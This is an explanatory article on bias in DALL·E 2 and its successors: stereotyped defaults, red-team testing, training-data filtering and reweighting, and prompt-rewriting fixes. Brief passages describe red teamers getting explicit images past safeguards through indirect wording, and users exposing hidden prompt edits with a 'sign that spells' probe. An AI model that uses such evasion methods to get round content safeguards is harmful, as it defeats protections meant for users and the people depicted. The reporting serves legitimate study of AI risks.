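# OpenAI's 2022 risks document for DALL·E 2: occupational stereotypes and white, Western defaults

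## What the risks document reported and how the tests were done

In April 2022, OpenAI announced DALL·E 2, an AI model that generates images from a written description, or prompt. The same prompt could produce several different images because the model started each one from fresh random noise. With the announcement, OpenAI published an account of the system's faults. Given only the word "builder" or "CEO", DALL·E 2 drew almost exclusively white men, while "nurse" or "flight attendant" produced images of women. These findings describe the 2022 system, and OpenAI replaced the DALL·E line with its GPT Image models in 2025.

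*A Friendly Face* (2023), a study of stereotypes in text-to-image systems, describes DALL·E 2 as having two components. The prior turns the prompt into a list of numbers that stands for a suitable image, and the decoder turns those numbers into a picture. The numbers give a position in the numerical space where CLIP, an earlier OpenAI model, places both images and text. OpenAI trained CLIP on a large collection of pictures with accompanying text, until matching pictures and captions landed close together and mismatched pairs landed far apart. OpenAI trained DALL·E 2 itself on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet, after filtering out violent and sexual ones, according to the company's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*. It trained the commercial version on licensed images as well as public ones.

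A sentence can mention a nurse without giving the nurse's sex or skin colour, but a picture usually has to show both. When a prompt names a person or a scene but no gender, race or place (an unspecified prompt), the model has to supply the missing details, and the ones it tends to supply are its defaults.

OpenAI had reason to expect skewed defaults because its own researchers had already found social biases in CLIP. For *Evaluating CLIP* (2021), they had the model sort 10,000 face photographs into categories, some of them crime-related. CLIP put about 18% of people aged 20 or under into the crime-related categories, compared with about 12% of people between 20 and 60 and none of those over 70. The figure for the youngest group dropped sharply when the researchers added a category for children, so part of the effect came from the choice of categories. The experiment is evidence that CLIP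 had learned such associations, but because sorting photographs is different from guiding image generation, it doesn't show how strongly they would appear in DALL·E 2's pictures.

### The preview and its rules

OpenAI called the first release a preview. According to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), about 400 people could use it, made up of employees, board members, and academics and artists the company had picked. They could use it only for non-commercial purposes, and OpenAI asked them not to share photorealistic images containing faces. Every picture carried a small bar of coloured squares to mark it as the system's work.

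OpenAI reported the faults in "DALL·E 2 Preview – Risks and Limitations", which five of its staff wrote (Pamela Mishkin, Lama Ahmad, Miles Brundage, Gretchen Krueger and Girish Sastry). The company posted it on the code-hosting site GitHub under the file name system-card.md. A system card is a developer's published account of a system's risks, tests and safeguards, and this was an early one. The evidence was preliminary, and the document's summary, which the AI Incident Database preserves, describes the contents as "initial findings on potential risks associated with DALL·E 2" and the measures OpenAI was taking against them.

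### Who tested the system

In February 2022, before the preview, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to act as a red team, a group that looks for a system's flaws and harmful outputs before wider release. Lama Ahmad later told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that they came from academic institutions and civil society organisations, and that their subjects included disinformation, bias and violent content.

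The testing was mostly manual, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024). People typed prompts and judged the resulting images. They did not have the training data, so a tester who noticed that every builder was a white man could report it, but could not check whether the captioned photographs used to train the model were just as skewed or whether the model had made the imbalance worse.

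One of the team's main suggestions was to limit the first release to trusted users. OpenAI took that advice, and Vox gave the company credit for doing so. OpenAI had released GPT-3, its earlier text generator, to vetted commercial customers while scholars were still testing it for bias against Muslims.

### What they found

The best-known findings concern jobs. The prompts "builder" and "CEO" returned almost only white men, while "flight attendant", "assistant" and "nurse" returned women. Vox reprinted the document's image grids for lawyers and flight attendants as examples of gender and racial bias. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 is pretty compliant but who is responsible anyway* cited the female flight attendants and male judges in OpenAI's launch material, with the stereotype showing most in images that looked like stock photographs.

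OpenAI also reported a broader pattern in which people tended to look white when the prompt didn't specify race, and scenes tended to look Western when it didn't specify a place. This is harder to notice than the job stereotypes because no single picture is wrong. A Western street, for example, is a good response to a request for a street. The skew is noticeable only across many pictures, or to a user who expected a scene that looked like home and didn't get one.

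The document also covered deliberate misuse. Fawzi's *DALL·E 2*, a newsletter issue from the week of the launch, listed the document's headings: explicit content, bias and representation, harassment, misinformation, economic effects and copyright. Filtering the training data had not removed the risk of sexual images. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that red teamers could get explicit pictures past the safeguards with indirect wording, and that OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before deployment. Likenesses of real people were another concern, because a convincing picture of someone doing something they never did can be used for harassment or political deception. DALL·E 2 also offered inpainting, in which the user marks part of an existing image for the model to redraw, and this could be misused to alter a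 photograph of a real person.

In May 2022, WIRED magazine reported that OpenAI had admitted to more bias in DALL·E 2 than in a smaller model. The smaller model cannot be the first DALL·E, which had 12 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training) compared with 3.5 billion for DALL·E 2, according to the trade publication TOPBOTS. Without rates of bias for both models, readers can't tell how large the difference was.

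### What a grid of pictures can show

OpenAI's published evidence for the job findings was a set of example grids, each showing a handful of images from one prompt. OpenAI did not report which prompts it tested, how it chose them, or how many images it generated for each. It also gave no rates and no baseline to compare a rate against.

The grids are still evidence of a skew. If a model drew men and women equally often, it would produce ten women in a row about once in a thousand tries. An all-female grid for "flight attendant" therefore makes an even split very unlikely, unless someone searched hundreds of grids for it, and OpenAI had little to gain by making its own product look worse. But the grids can't distinguish a rate of 75% from one of 99%. That matters for the charge of stereotype amplification, which means that the generated images are more lopsided than some stated baseline, such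 as labour statistics. Most flight attendants are women, so a model that drew women 75% of the time might be reproducing the workforce, while one that drew them 99% of the time would be exaggerating it.

A case from the red team shows how far a small sample goes. One member told WIRED that eight out of eight images for prompts about prisoners or angry men showed men of colour. Suppose the eight were independent draws, each with the same probability $p$ of showing a man of colour. The chance of getting eight in a row is then $p^8$. The usual 95% interval keeps every value of $p$ for which that chance is at least 2.5%, and the smallest such value is

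$$0.025^{1/8} \approx 0.63.$$

The interval therefore runs from about 63% to 100%, so the observation is consistent with anything from a tendency of less than two to one to a rule without exceptions. A result of 100 out of 100 would have raised the lower end to 96%.

Whether even 100% would be excessive depends on the comparison. Most men in the world are not white, so eight men of colour out of eight is unremarkable compared with the world's population, but it is very unusual compared with DALL·E 2's other output. In a later test, *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023) found that 70% or more of the people shown were white when the prompt described just a person. If men of colour appeared 30% of the time whatever the prompt, eight in a row would happen about once in 15,000 tries. The anecdote is disturbing because DALL·E 2 showed mostly white people by default, but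 not when the prompt described an angry man or a man in a cell.

The baseline in that calculation comes from a different test at a different time, and the calculation doesn't correct for how the prompts were chosen. The red teamer picked prompts likely to expose a problem, as red teamers are supposed to. Eight hits on those prompts show that the problem exists, but they can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

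### The prompts OpenAI left out

A test for social bias in text-to-image models, with a sampling plan, already existed. Researchers at the University of North Carolina published it in February 2022 in *DALL-Eval* (Cho, Zala and Bansal, 2022). They wrote 145 prompts that should carry no information about gender or race: 85 with professions, 39 with objects, 6 with political words and 15 with other descriptions, such as "rich person". Each model produced nine images per prompt, and five crowdworkers chose the most prominent gender and race in each set of nine.

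The score measures how far the results lie from an even split. Let $p_i$ be the share of prompts that went to category $i$, $\bar{p}$ the even share (one half for two genders, one quarter for four racial groups) and $N$ the number of categories. The score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-\bar{p})^2}.$$

It is zero for a perfectly even split. If every prompt goes to one category, it reaches 0.5 for gender and 0.433 for race.

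OpenAI had not released the first DALL·E, so Cho and colleagues ran the bias test on two public imitations of it. On gender, ruDALL-E-XL scored 0.304, which corresponds to about 80% of prompts coming out male, and minDALL-E scored 0.185, or about 69% male. On race, they scored 0.417 and 0.401, close to the maximum, with a skew towards white. The team also tried using CLIP in place of the crowdworkers. Its judgments matched people's well on gender but hardly at all on race, so the team recommended human judges for race.

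An even four-way split matches few real populations, so the baseline is open to dispute, but anyone with the counts can substitute another because the baseline is stated. None of this work tested DALL·E 2, which came out two months later.

According to WIRED, the DALL-Eval team suggested prompts to OpenAI for testing DALL·E 2, including "terrorist" and "savage". The risks document left them out, and OpenAI withheld the images. These words are the most likely to link an ethnic group with something contemptible, which is a worse fault than drawing too few female builders. A company would understandably not want such pictures in circulation, but publishing counts without the pictures would have addressed much of that concern. The document contained no counts.

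### Objections to the release

WIRED reported that several red teamers wanted OpenAI to release DALL·E 2 without the ability to generate faces. OpenAI kept that ability but restricted the sharing of faces. In *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, published on 18 May, Jang (2022) wrote that OpenAI believed the restriction had "been effective in limiting potential harm" and would keep it in place as the company began admitting up to 1,000 new users a week. By then, users had made more than 3 million images. OpenAI's systems had flagged less than 0.05% of downloaded or publicly shared images as possible breaches of its content policy, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags.

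Those rates are a poor measure of stereotyping, because a page of white male chief executives breaks no content policy. The sharing rule kept biased images of faces from spreading, but also from reaching outsiders who might have counted them.

Hannah Rose Kirk, a researcher at Oxford, told WIRED that the model gave a Western look to scenes that could have been set anywhere, and that text filters, which block prompts containing certain words, can erase some groups of people. The filters block a word regardless of why the user typed it, so blocking a group's name to stop people from abusing it also stops members of the group from making pictures of themselves. OpenAI knew of a related trade-off in training, where removing sexual images had led the model to draw fewer women. Jang's update described improved text filters but gave no figures on whom they affected.

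Vox asked why OpenAI would release a model that it knew to be biased. Miles Brundage, then the company's head of policy research and one of the document's five authors, answered that nobody had a foolproof solution to bias, so much of the work was being open with users about the bias that remained. He added that a limited release teaches researchers things they can't predict, and that "it's valuable to get in contact with reality". Vox replied that many of the problems were already known. That is a fair reply about the job stereotypes, which could be discovered without 400 users. But OpenAI credited the preview with improving its understanding of the system in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, which announced a July 2022 change to how the system depicts people whose characteristics aren't specified.

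Another reason, Brundage said, was that some researchers inside OpenAI were keen to release the model because they saw others catching up. The risks document had warned that the preview "could motivate various actors to increase their investment in related technologies".

Another objection is to the vocabulary of system cards like this one. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) argues that they rarely name whiteness, and that they treat an accurate portrait of Western visual culture as a "bias" to be fixed. OpenAI did report that the people DALL·E 2 generated by default looked white, so the disagreement is over whether that skew is a malfunction. An engineer can aim to remove a malfunction, but if the model has accurately learned a lopsided record, someone has to decide what the pictures should show instead, and no test of the model can settle that.

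### Red teaming as a method

OpenAI dates its external red teaming to DALL·E 2 and has since acknowledged the method's limits. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), for the successor model, states that red teaming was not meant to be a comprehensive assessment. Ahmad and colleagues (four authors, two of whom also worked on the 2022 document) call it "not a panacea". They warn that findings go out of date as a system changes, and the July 2022 change made the April grids outdated within about three months. They also point to the strain on testers who spend their days with harmful material, especially members of marginalised groups, and to the research advantage that invited testers gain from early access.

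They propose addressing the lack of numbers by using red teamers' prompts as seeds for larger automated tests. OpenAI did this for DALL·E 3, using one language model to write many more similar prompts and another to check how the system handled them. They list misinformation, sexual content and self-harm as the gaps that red teaming exposed in DALL·E 3, but not stereotyping.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a 2024 paper by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, examined six red-teaming exercises on systems that included GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, but not DALL·E 2. Testers found risky behaviour in every exercise, but none of the exercises led to a decision not to release. The organisers published specific examples of the testers' findings in only half of the cases. Feffer and colleagues argue that the make-up of a team biases what it finds, and that outside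 testers may be more willing than employees to recommend blocking a release but usually lack the power to block it.

The DALL·E 2 exercise fits this description fairly well, though OpenAI did publish examples. OpenAI accepted the advice to start with a small group of trusted users, which was compatible with an April launch, but declined the advice to exclude faces, which would have changed the product. Ahmad and colleagues write that red teaming needs thresholds set by someone outside the company and accountability for the risks it uncovers. For stereotypes, OpenAI had published only pictures, with no rate to which a threshold could apply.

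## How training data and its filtering shaped who appears

The first place to look for the source of DALL·E 2's white male builders and chief executives is its training data, because a generative model learns to imitate the pictures it trains on. In the simplest case, a share $q$ of the people in the training set are men, and the model draws a man with probability $s$. Likelihood training, a standard method, adjusts $s$ to make the following average penalty, or loss, as small as possible:

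$$-q\log s-(1-q)\log(1-s).$$

The minimum is at $s=q$, so a training set with 70% men produces a model that draws men 70% of the time. DALL·E 2's training was more complicated, but OpenAI started from the same principle in its June 2022 post on how it had altered the training data.

Outside researchers couldn't inspect DALL·E 2's training data, so the best test of the principle comes from LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to find nearly 200 million human figures in the collection and label their apparent gender and race. About 42% looked male and 35% female. About 28% looked white, roughly four times the share of the next largest group, but the software could not assign a race to more than half of the figures.

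The team then took a long list of social roles, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each, they compared the share of women in the captioned pictures with the share in images that Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model with similar training data, generated for the same word. In a linear fit, the share in the captioned pictures explained about 64% of the variation between roles in the generated images. The test was inconclusive for race because too few captions paired these words with people who weren't white.

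### The filter

OpenAI removed violent and sexual pictures before training because a model trained on them would produce similar ones on request and might do so even for innocent prompts. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, another reason was that sexual content could disproportionately harm women.

For each category, OpenAI wrote a definition, gathered a few hundred examples of what did and didn't fit it, and trained a classifier on them. It then improved the classifiers by active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose the pictures that people label next. To reduce false alarms, OpenAI set the classifier to flag nearly everything suspicious and had people label the flagged pictures. Most were harmless, so the labellers also saw less unpleasant material.

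That procedure can't find the violent or sexual pictures a classifier misses. To find those, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different splits of the labelled examples and picked out the pictures they often missed. It then searched the unlabelled collection for similar-looking images, and people labelled those as well.

OpenAI set the final classifiers to miss as few policy-violating images as possible. It reasoned that it could always add to a model's training later, but would struggle to remove something the model had already learned. As a result, the filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of those images did not violate the content policy.

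To check the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, the model that preceded DALL·E 2, with the same settings, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. The filtered version produced less explicit material, as intended. But OpenAI also reported, without giving counts, that for the prompt "a ceo" the unfiltered version drew more men than women, while the filtered version drew almost only men.

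OpenAI offered two hypotheses for why its filters removed more images of women. The original collection might show women in sexual contexts more often than men, so even an accurate filter would remove more of them. The way OpenAI built the classifiers or defined the categories might also have biased them towards removing harmless pictures of women. OpenAI suspected both, and the large number of false removals made the second plausible. Its filters had made uneven errors before. When Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) built a filter to remove pictures of people for *GLIDE*, an early version missed some people who were in poor light or partly hidden.

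### Why the caption counts don't explain the CEO result

OpenAI also counted words in the captions before and after filtering. The frequency of "woman" fell by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. This fits the suspicion that the filters removed more women, but the difference is too small to explain the CEO result. If the two words had started out equally common, the share for "woman" after filtering would be

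$$\frac{0.86}{0.86+0.94}\approx 0.478.$$

A model that imitated this data would go from 50% women to about 47.8%, which nobody would notice in a page of pictures.

However, a total can hide much larger losses in particular contexts. For example, if the classifiers wrongly flagged studio portraits of women in business dress, female executives could nearly disappear from the data while the count for "woman" barely changed. OpenAI published no counts by context, so this is only a possibility.

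The count of "woman" and "man" also leaves out the training captions that most closely match a prompt like "a ceo", because those captions contain no gender word either. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) looked at training pictures whose captions included "engineer". Women made up 25% of the people in them overall, but only 10% where the caption had no gender word. People tend to mention gender when it is unusual for the job. Among captions for mechanics, 68% of those for women gave the person's gender, compared with 30% of those for men.

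The way a diffusion model produces its pictures might have widened the gap further. GLIDE and DALL·E 2 start from random noise and remove it in small steps. At each step, the model predicts the noise once with the prompt $c$ and once without it ($\emptyset$), then combines the two predictions:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon(\emptyset)+s\,[\epsilon(c)-\epsilon(\emptyset)].$$

This is classifier-free guidance, where $s$ is the guidance scale. At $s=1$, the result is the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Higher values give pictures that look more realistic and fit the prompt better, but vary less.

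A rough calculation shows what guidance could do to a gender ratio. Let $R_c$ be the ratio of women to men in the training pictures that fit the prompt, and $R$ the ratio in the whole training set. If all pictures of one gender respond to guidance alike, which is a simplification, the ratio in the output is

$$R_c^{\,s}\,R^{\,1-s}.$$

If the filter had removed the same share of women in every context, it would have multiplied both $R_c$ and $R$ by 0.86/0.94, or about 0.915. The powers cancel, so the output ratio would change by the same factor at any guidance scale. If the filter had removed only women shown as chief executives, $R_c$ would change but $R$ would barely change. At a guidance scale of 3, the output ratio would then change by roughly the cube of the factor for $R_c$.

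If the unfiltered GLIDE drew 30% women for "a ceo" and the filtered one drew 5% (invented figures, since OpenAI gave none), then without guidance the filter would have had to delete about 88% of the pictures of female chief executives while keeping all the men. At a guidance scale of 3, which Nichol and colleagues used in their human evaluations, deleting half of them would have been enough. Half is still a lot for a filter that removed 5% of all the pictures. Context-specific losses and guidance together are a plausible explanation, but this is an inference, and OpenAI may have looked at too few pictures to see the true rates.

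There is direct evidence that guidance amplifies bias. Nichol and colleagues saw it in a small public version of GLIDE, which tended to draw church-like buildings for "a religious place" and did so more strongly with guidance. (That version is not the filtered model of the 2022 comparison, because OpenAI had removed pictures of people from its training data.)

The effect on gender appears in a more recent model, FLUX.2, from 2025. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the model's output at low and high guidance, using four prompt wordings for each of 25 occupations. Stronger guidance pushed the output further towards men in 96% of cases for occupations in which most US workers are men, but further towards women in only 40% of cases for occupations in which most are women. The team attributes this difference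 to the model's pictures leaning female when it has no prompt, because guidance moves the output away from what the model would draw without one.

DALL·E 2 may have been less affected by this than GLIDE. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022), which introduced DALL·E 2's design, reports that stronger guidance made GLIDE's pictures converge on similar camera angles, colours and sizes. In the new design, the prior fixes the content before the decoder starts, so guiding the decoder did not reduce variety in the same way. People comparing the two systems' images judged the version with a diffusion prior more diverse than GLIDE about 70% of the time. These tests didn't count men and women, so it is a guess that the advantage extends to gender. If it does, the CEO comparison overstates the effect the filter would have had on DALL·E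 2.

### Reweighting the remaining pictures

OpenAI didn't want the explicit pictures back, so it made some of the remaining ones count for more in training. It adapted a method from Choi, Grover and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, who had used a small reference dataset to correct a large biased one. OpenAI's reference was the unfiltered data. Each image $x$ gets the weight

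$$w(x)=\frac{P_{\text{unfiltered}}(x)}{P_{\text{filtered}}(x)},$$

which is how common such an image is in the unfiltered data relative to the filtered data. The weighted average loss over the filtered data then equals the plain average over the unfiltered data, provided that every kind of image in the unfiltered set still occurs in the filtered one.

Nobody can look up these frequencies for a photograph, but a classifier can estimate their ratio. OpenAI trained one to estimate $p$, the probability that an image came from the unfiltered set, given equal odds beforehand. In that case

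$$p=\frac{P_{\text{unfiltered}}}{P_{\text{unfiltered}}+P_{\text{filtered}}},\qquad w=\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

An image with $p=0.8$ is four times as common in the unfiltered data, so its weight is 4.

OpenAI illustrated how filtering can change a dataset's balance with an example that starts with equal numbers of cat and dog pictures. A filter that removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs leaves twice as many cats as dogs.

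| | Cats | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Share before filtering | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Share after filtering | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| $p$ | 3/7 | 3/5 |
| Weight $p/(1-p)$ | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Share after filtering × weight | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each dog counts twice as much as each cat, which restores the even split. OpenAI's version of the example doubles the loss for dogs, which has the same effect because only the ratio of the weights matters.

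This method needs a weak classifier. A powerful one could learn to reproduce the filter itself. It would then identify every removed picture, but those pictures aren't in the training data, and it would score surviving cats and dogs the same. In the example, 37.5% of the pictures survive, so every survivor would get a weight of 0.375, and the proportion of cats to dogs would stay the same.

OpenAI used a linear probe on a small CLIP model, which is a classifier that only multiplies CLIP's numbers for an image by fixed amounts and adds the results. Such a probe can detect that dogs have become scarcer, but not which dogs the filter removed. If the filter removed images of female executives at a much higher rate than images of women in general, the probe could probably correct this only as far as CLIP's numbers distinguish female executives.

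After OpenAI trained the filtered GLIDE model further with these weights, its images for the prompts that had shown bias were much closer to the unfiltered model's. OpenAI also recounted the words in the captions, weighting each word by its image's weight, and the reductions shrank to 1% and −1%.

The post is inconsistent about which figure belongs to which word. It names "man" and "woman" in that order, then gives their earlier reductions as 14% and 6%, although it had previously reported 14% for "woman" and 6% for "man". Most likely, "woman" became 1% less frequent and "man" 1% more, which is also the order in The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer*. The choice makes little difference, because if the two words started out equally frequent, the share for "woman" would be 49.5% on this reading and 50.5% on the other.

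The count is a fair check on the method because the weights came from images alone and the test used text. But it only measures totals, which couldn't explain the original CEO result. The only evidence that the method fixed the results for that prompt is OpenAI's description of the pictures.

For DALL·E 3, in 2023, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. OpenAI reported that this enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating women, but gave no figures for the reduction.

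### The bias in the original data

Reweighting could undo only the bias that the filter had added. OpenAI wanted to keep the filtered model from being more biased than the unfiltered one. It described the biases in the original dataset as a difficult problem that it was still studying and that was outside the post's scope. Even perfect weights would have reproduced the unfiltered model, which already generated more images of men than of women for "a ceo".

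According to Ramesh and colleagues, the production version of the model was trained on data filtered for aesthetic quality as well as safety. The June post has no figures on whom the aesthetic filter removed.

It also gives no before-and-after figures for words about race or place, so it offers no evidence that filtering caused the white and Western defaults. If OpenAI's collection resembled LAION-400M, the images before filtering are the more likely source. Correcting those defaults would require a target other than the mix of images in the data, and OpenAI introduced one in July 2022 through a change applied when a user requested an image.

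## What OpenAI changed after the preview began

On 18 July 2022, OpenAI switched on a technique meant to make DALL·E 2's pictures of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". It worked at the system level, acting when a user made a request, and didn't involve retraining the model. It applied to prompts that described a person without giving race or gender; OpenAI's example was "firefighter". Two days later, OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) announced a paid service and plans to invite a million people. It also described the technique again, with "CEO" as the example.

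The world's population is an odd target for pictures of firefighters, because most firefighters are men. Pictures that met the target would show about half women, a far larger share than at most fire stations. OpenAI also described no change to scenes without people, so its announcement didn't address DALL·E 2's tendency to draw Western places.

The only evidence OpenAI gave was an internal evaluation in which users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds once the technique was on. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rate, the number of users or the prompts. If 12 is a ratio of probabilities, the starting rate was at most 1/12, or about 8.3%, because the later rate can't exceed 100%. The rate could have risen from 1% to 12%, or from 8% to 96%. If 12 is a ratio of odds, the starting rate could have been much higher. For example, a rise from 50%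 to about 92% also multiplies the odds by 12.

### The words on the signs

OpenAI didn't explain how the technique worked, but users soon worked out a likely explanation. Offert and Phan recount an experiment that Andy Baio posted on Twitter the same day. He gave DALL·E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells" and got pictures of people holding signs with words like "woman", "black" and "Asian". The Daily Beast's *Image Generators Like DALL-E Are Mimicking Our Worst Biases* described a similar test with "person holding a sign that says". Baio concluded that the system was adding such words to the end of some prompts. In these tests the added word completed the sentence, so the model drew it on the sign.

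This is strong evidence that the system added words, because retraining the model wouldn't readily explain the word "female" on a placard. But the pictures can't show how often the system added a word or how it chose one, because users naturally posted the most revealing examples. Baio's prompt, as Offert and Phan quote it, doesn't mention a person, so OpenAI may have used the technique more widely than it described.

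In its two July posts, OpenAI said only that it applied the technique at the system level, and to which prompts. It disclosed more about DALL·E 3 in 2023, when it said that ChatGPT rewrote users' prompts to specify more diverse people. But DALL·E 3 was a different system, so this doesn't establish what OpenAI did in 2022.

### What an added word can do

A small model shows how much such a technique could change. Suppose that DALL·E 2 draws men in 97% of its images for some job, and that the system adds "male" or "female", with equal probability, to a share $q$ of requests. If the model always follows the added word, the share of men becomes

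$$0.97(1-q)+0.5q.$$

OpenAI published neither a baseline nor a value for $q$, so the numbers here are illustrative. At $q=0.5$, men would make up 73.5% of the images.

DALL·E 2 returned four images for each prompt. If the system made a separate choice for each image, the chance that all four show men would fall from about 89% to 29%. If it added one word to the whole request, the chance would fall only to about 69%, because all four images would share that word. The overall share of men is the same in both cases, but users would see a mixed set much more often if the choices were separate.

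In the same model, a moderate change could also produce a roughly twelvefold improvement. If 98.5% of images show men at the start and half of the images then get a separate choice, the chance of at least one woman among the four would rise from about 6% to 70%, but about three quarters of all the images would still show men. OpenAI's evaluators were judging race as well as gender, so this isn't a reconstruction of their test.

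Whatever the value of $q$, the underlying model stays the same. When the system adds nothing, it still draws men 97% of the time.

### Was it a fix?

Casey Fiesler, who studies the ethics of AI at the University of Colorado Boulder, told The Daily Beast that the technique was technically "a band-aid" because the bias was still in the system. But she said it was better than nothing, and she preferred it to getting only white men. People who look at a picture don't see how the system produced it, so the output is what matters to them. When commenters asked her why AI shouldn't reflect a world with more male than female scientists, she asked what was wrong with reflecting a better world.

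Offert and Phan accept that the pictures improved, but they object that OpenAI left the model's whiteness intact and changed the user's words instead: "It did not fix the model but the user." In their view, OpenAI treats its model as a finished picture of visual culture and its customers as the part that needs correcting. They also call the change largely self-serving, since it coincided with the commercial launch.

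Fiesler's argument is stronger for the pictures that the technique changed. A user who asked for a chief executive and got a woman saw a different picture, regardless of where the word "female" came from. Offert and Phan's point matters more for anything that adding a word about race or gender can't change. For example, *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022) found varied skin tones and gender features in DALL·E's pictures of occupations, but subtler biases elsewhere.

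Some users objected to the hidden editing itself. In *DALLE*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one complained that people choose their words carefully to get a particular result, and that changing them without consent can spoil it. In another thread, *WOW, massive unwanted diversity injected into Dall-E API prompt*, a user posted a rewritten prompt for a farm scene in which a Hispanic boy has a South Asian mother, a black father and a white younger brother. The user conceded that the original prompt hadn't specified anyone's race or the country, and thought the picture didn't show the diversity very well.

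An added word can also contradict what the prompt implies. A request for the founding fathers of the United States names no race or gender but, unlike "firefighter", it implies both. Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, include Google's Gemini among the image generators that produced inappropriate diversity after their makers tried to correct stereotypes. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), a study of historical accuracy, tested DALL·E 3 but not Gemini because Google had stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people in February 2024.

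### DALL·E 3 and the rewritten prompt

OpenAI's system card for DALL·E 3, published in October 2023, reported defaults much like those of DALL·E 2. In an early trial, people in the generated images tended to look white, young and female, and the model leaned towards a Western point of view. OpenAI responded by tuning ChatGPT's instructions for rewriting prompts so that it would fill in people's characteristics when a user had not specified them.

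OpenAI scored several versions of this system on how well they modified prompts. The scores combine accuracy on various sub-tasks and are useful only for comparing the versions. The untuned instructions scored 60.8 and the tuned ones 64.0. Adding a second rewriting step, with a language model trained for the purpose, raised the score to 77.1. OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0 instead of the one that scored 77.1, citing speed, performance and the user's experience.

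The card gives examples of what can go wrong when software adds details that the user left out. In a prompt about tiny potato kings, it added a middle-aged Filipino man with tan skin and a young white woman with freckles to the potato citizens. In another example, adding "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man in a park changed the background as well as the man. Some requests could also get past the diversity instructions. When a user asked for two people who worked at "The Bank of the People" holding signs saying "we the people", this could happen, and the pictures came out very similar. This supports Offert and Phan's view that the rewriting left the old defaults in place.

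OpenAI also dropped the accuracy claim it had made in July 2022 and said instead that its choices might not match the make-up of any specific culture or region. This describes the system more honestly, but it leaves no stated population to check the results against.

### The figures for GPT-4o

In March 2025, OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o, a model that also handled text in ChatGPT. Unlike the 2022 document, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports a set of demographic rates and compares them between GPT-4o and DALL·E 3. OpenAI gave both models prompts such as "a doctor" and "a happy person", and used automated tools to classify the people in the images. The table shows the results for prompts about one person.

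| | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 86% | 79% |
| White | 90% | 67% |
| Black | 0% | 19% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Prompts with more than one gender in 20 images | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts with more than one race in 20 images | 52% | 85% |

GPT-4o did better than DALL·E 3 on every row, but OpenAI acknowledged that the output was still mostly male. DALL·E 3's results are surprisingly lopsided, given that the system was supposed to diversify people by rewriting prompts. They also show far more men than women, although OpenAI had found in 2023 that the model tended to generate women. The prompts may explain the difference, because the 2023 finding was based on whatever early users asked for, while the 2025 test used a set of open descriptions.

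The row on gender in 20 images is the most telling. For 54% of the prompts, GPT-4o drew the same gender all 20 times. If each prompt had matched the overall share of 79% men, a run of 20 men would have happened less than 1% of the time, so most prompts must have been much more lopsided than the total.

OpenAI's other measure, Shannon entropy, points the same way. For two genders, with a share $p$ of men, it is

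$$H=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 0 if everyone has the same gender and 1 for an even split. A share of 79% gives 0.74, but OpenAI reported 0.27, presumably because it calculated the entropy for each prompt and then averaged. A value of 0.27 corresponds to a split of about 95 to 5. So a user who asked for one particular kind of person would usually still have got an almost uniform set. Prompts for groups were much more balanced, with 56% men and an entropy of 0.95.

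The racial mix moved closer to the world's population in some respects and further from it in others. Asia has more than half of the world's people, but the East Asian, Indian and Southeast Asian categories together made up only 4% of the people in GPT-4o's single-person images, down from 7% for DALL·E 3. The white share fell, and the black share rose by most of that amount. OpenAI wrote that its data didn't imply a single correct balance, and that it hoped to eventually adapt open prompts to the user's location. That would be a third target, after the world's population in 2022 and a deliberately broad mix in 2023.

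OpenAI also tested for the opposite error, which had embarrassed Google. It used prompts whose context should determine people's appearance, such as "The founding fathers", and counted how often the images matched. GPT-4o scored 97% and DALL·E 3 scored 92%, so the gain in variety didn't reduce historical accuracy, at least on OpenAI's own prompts. The company planned to make further improvements by adding more diverse examples to the later stages of training, which would change the model itself, as critics of the 2022 technique had wanted.

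OpenAI's newest system cards don't show whether this worked. The *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April, has no demographic figures, and neither does the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), from September. Both mostly cover images that break the company's rules.

### Likenesses of real people

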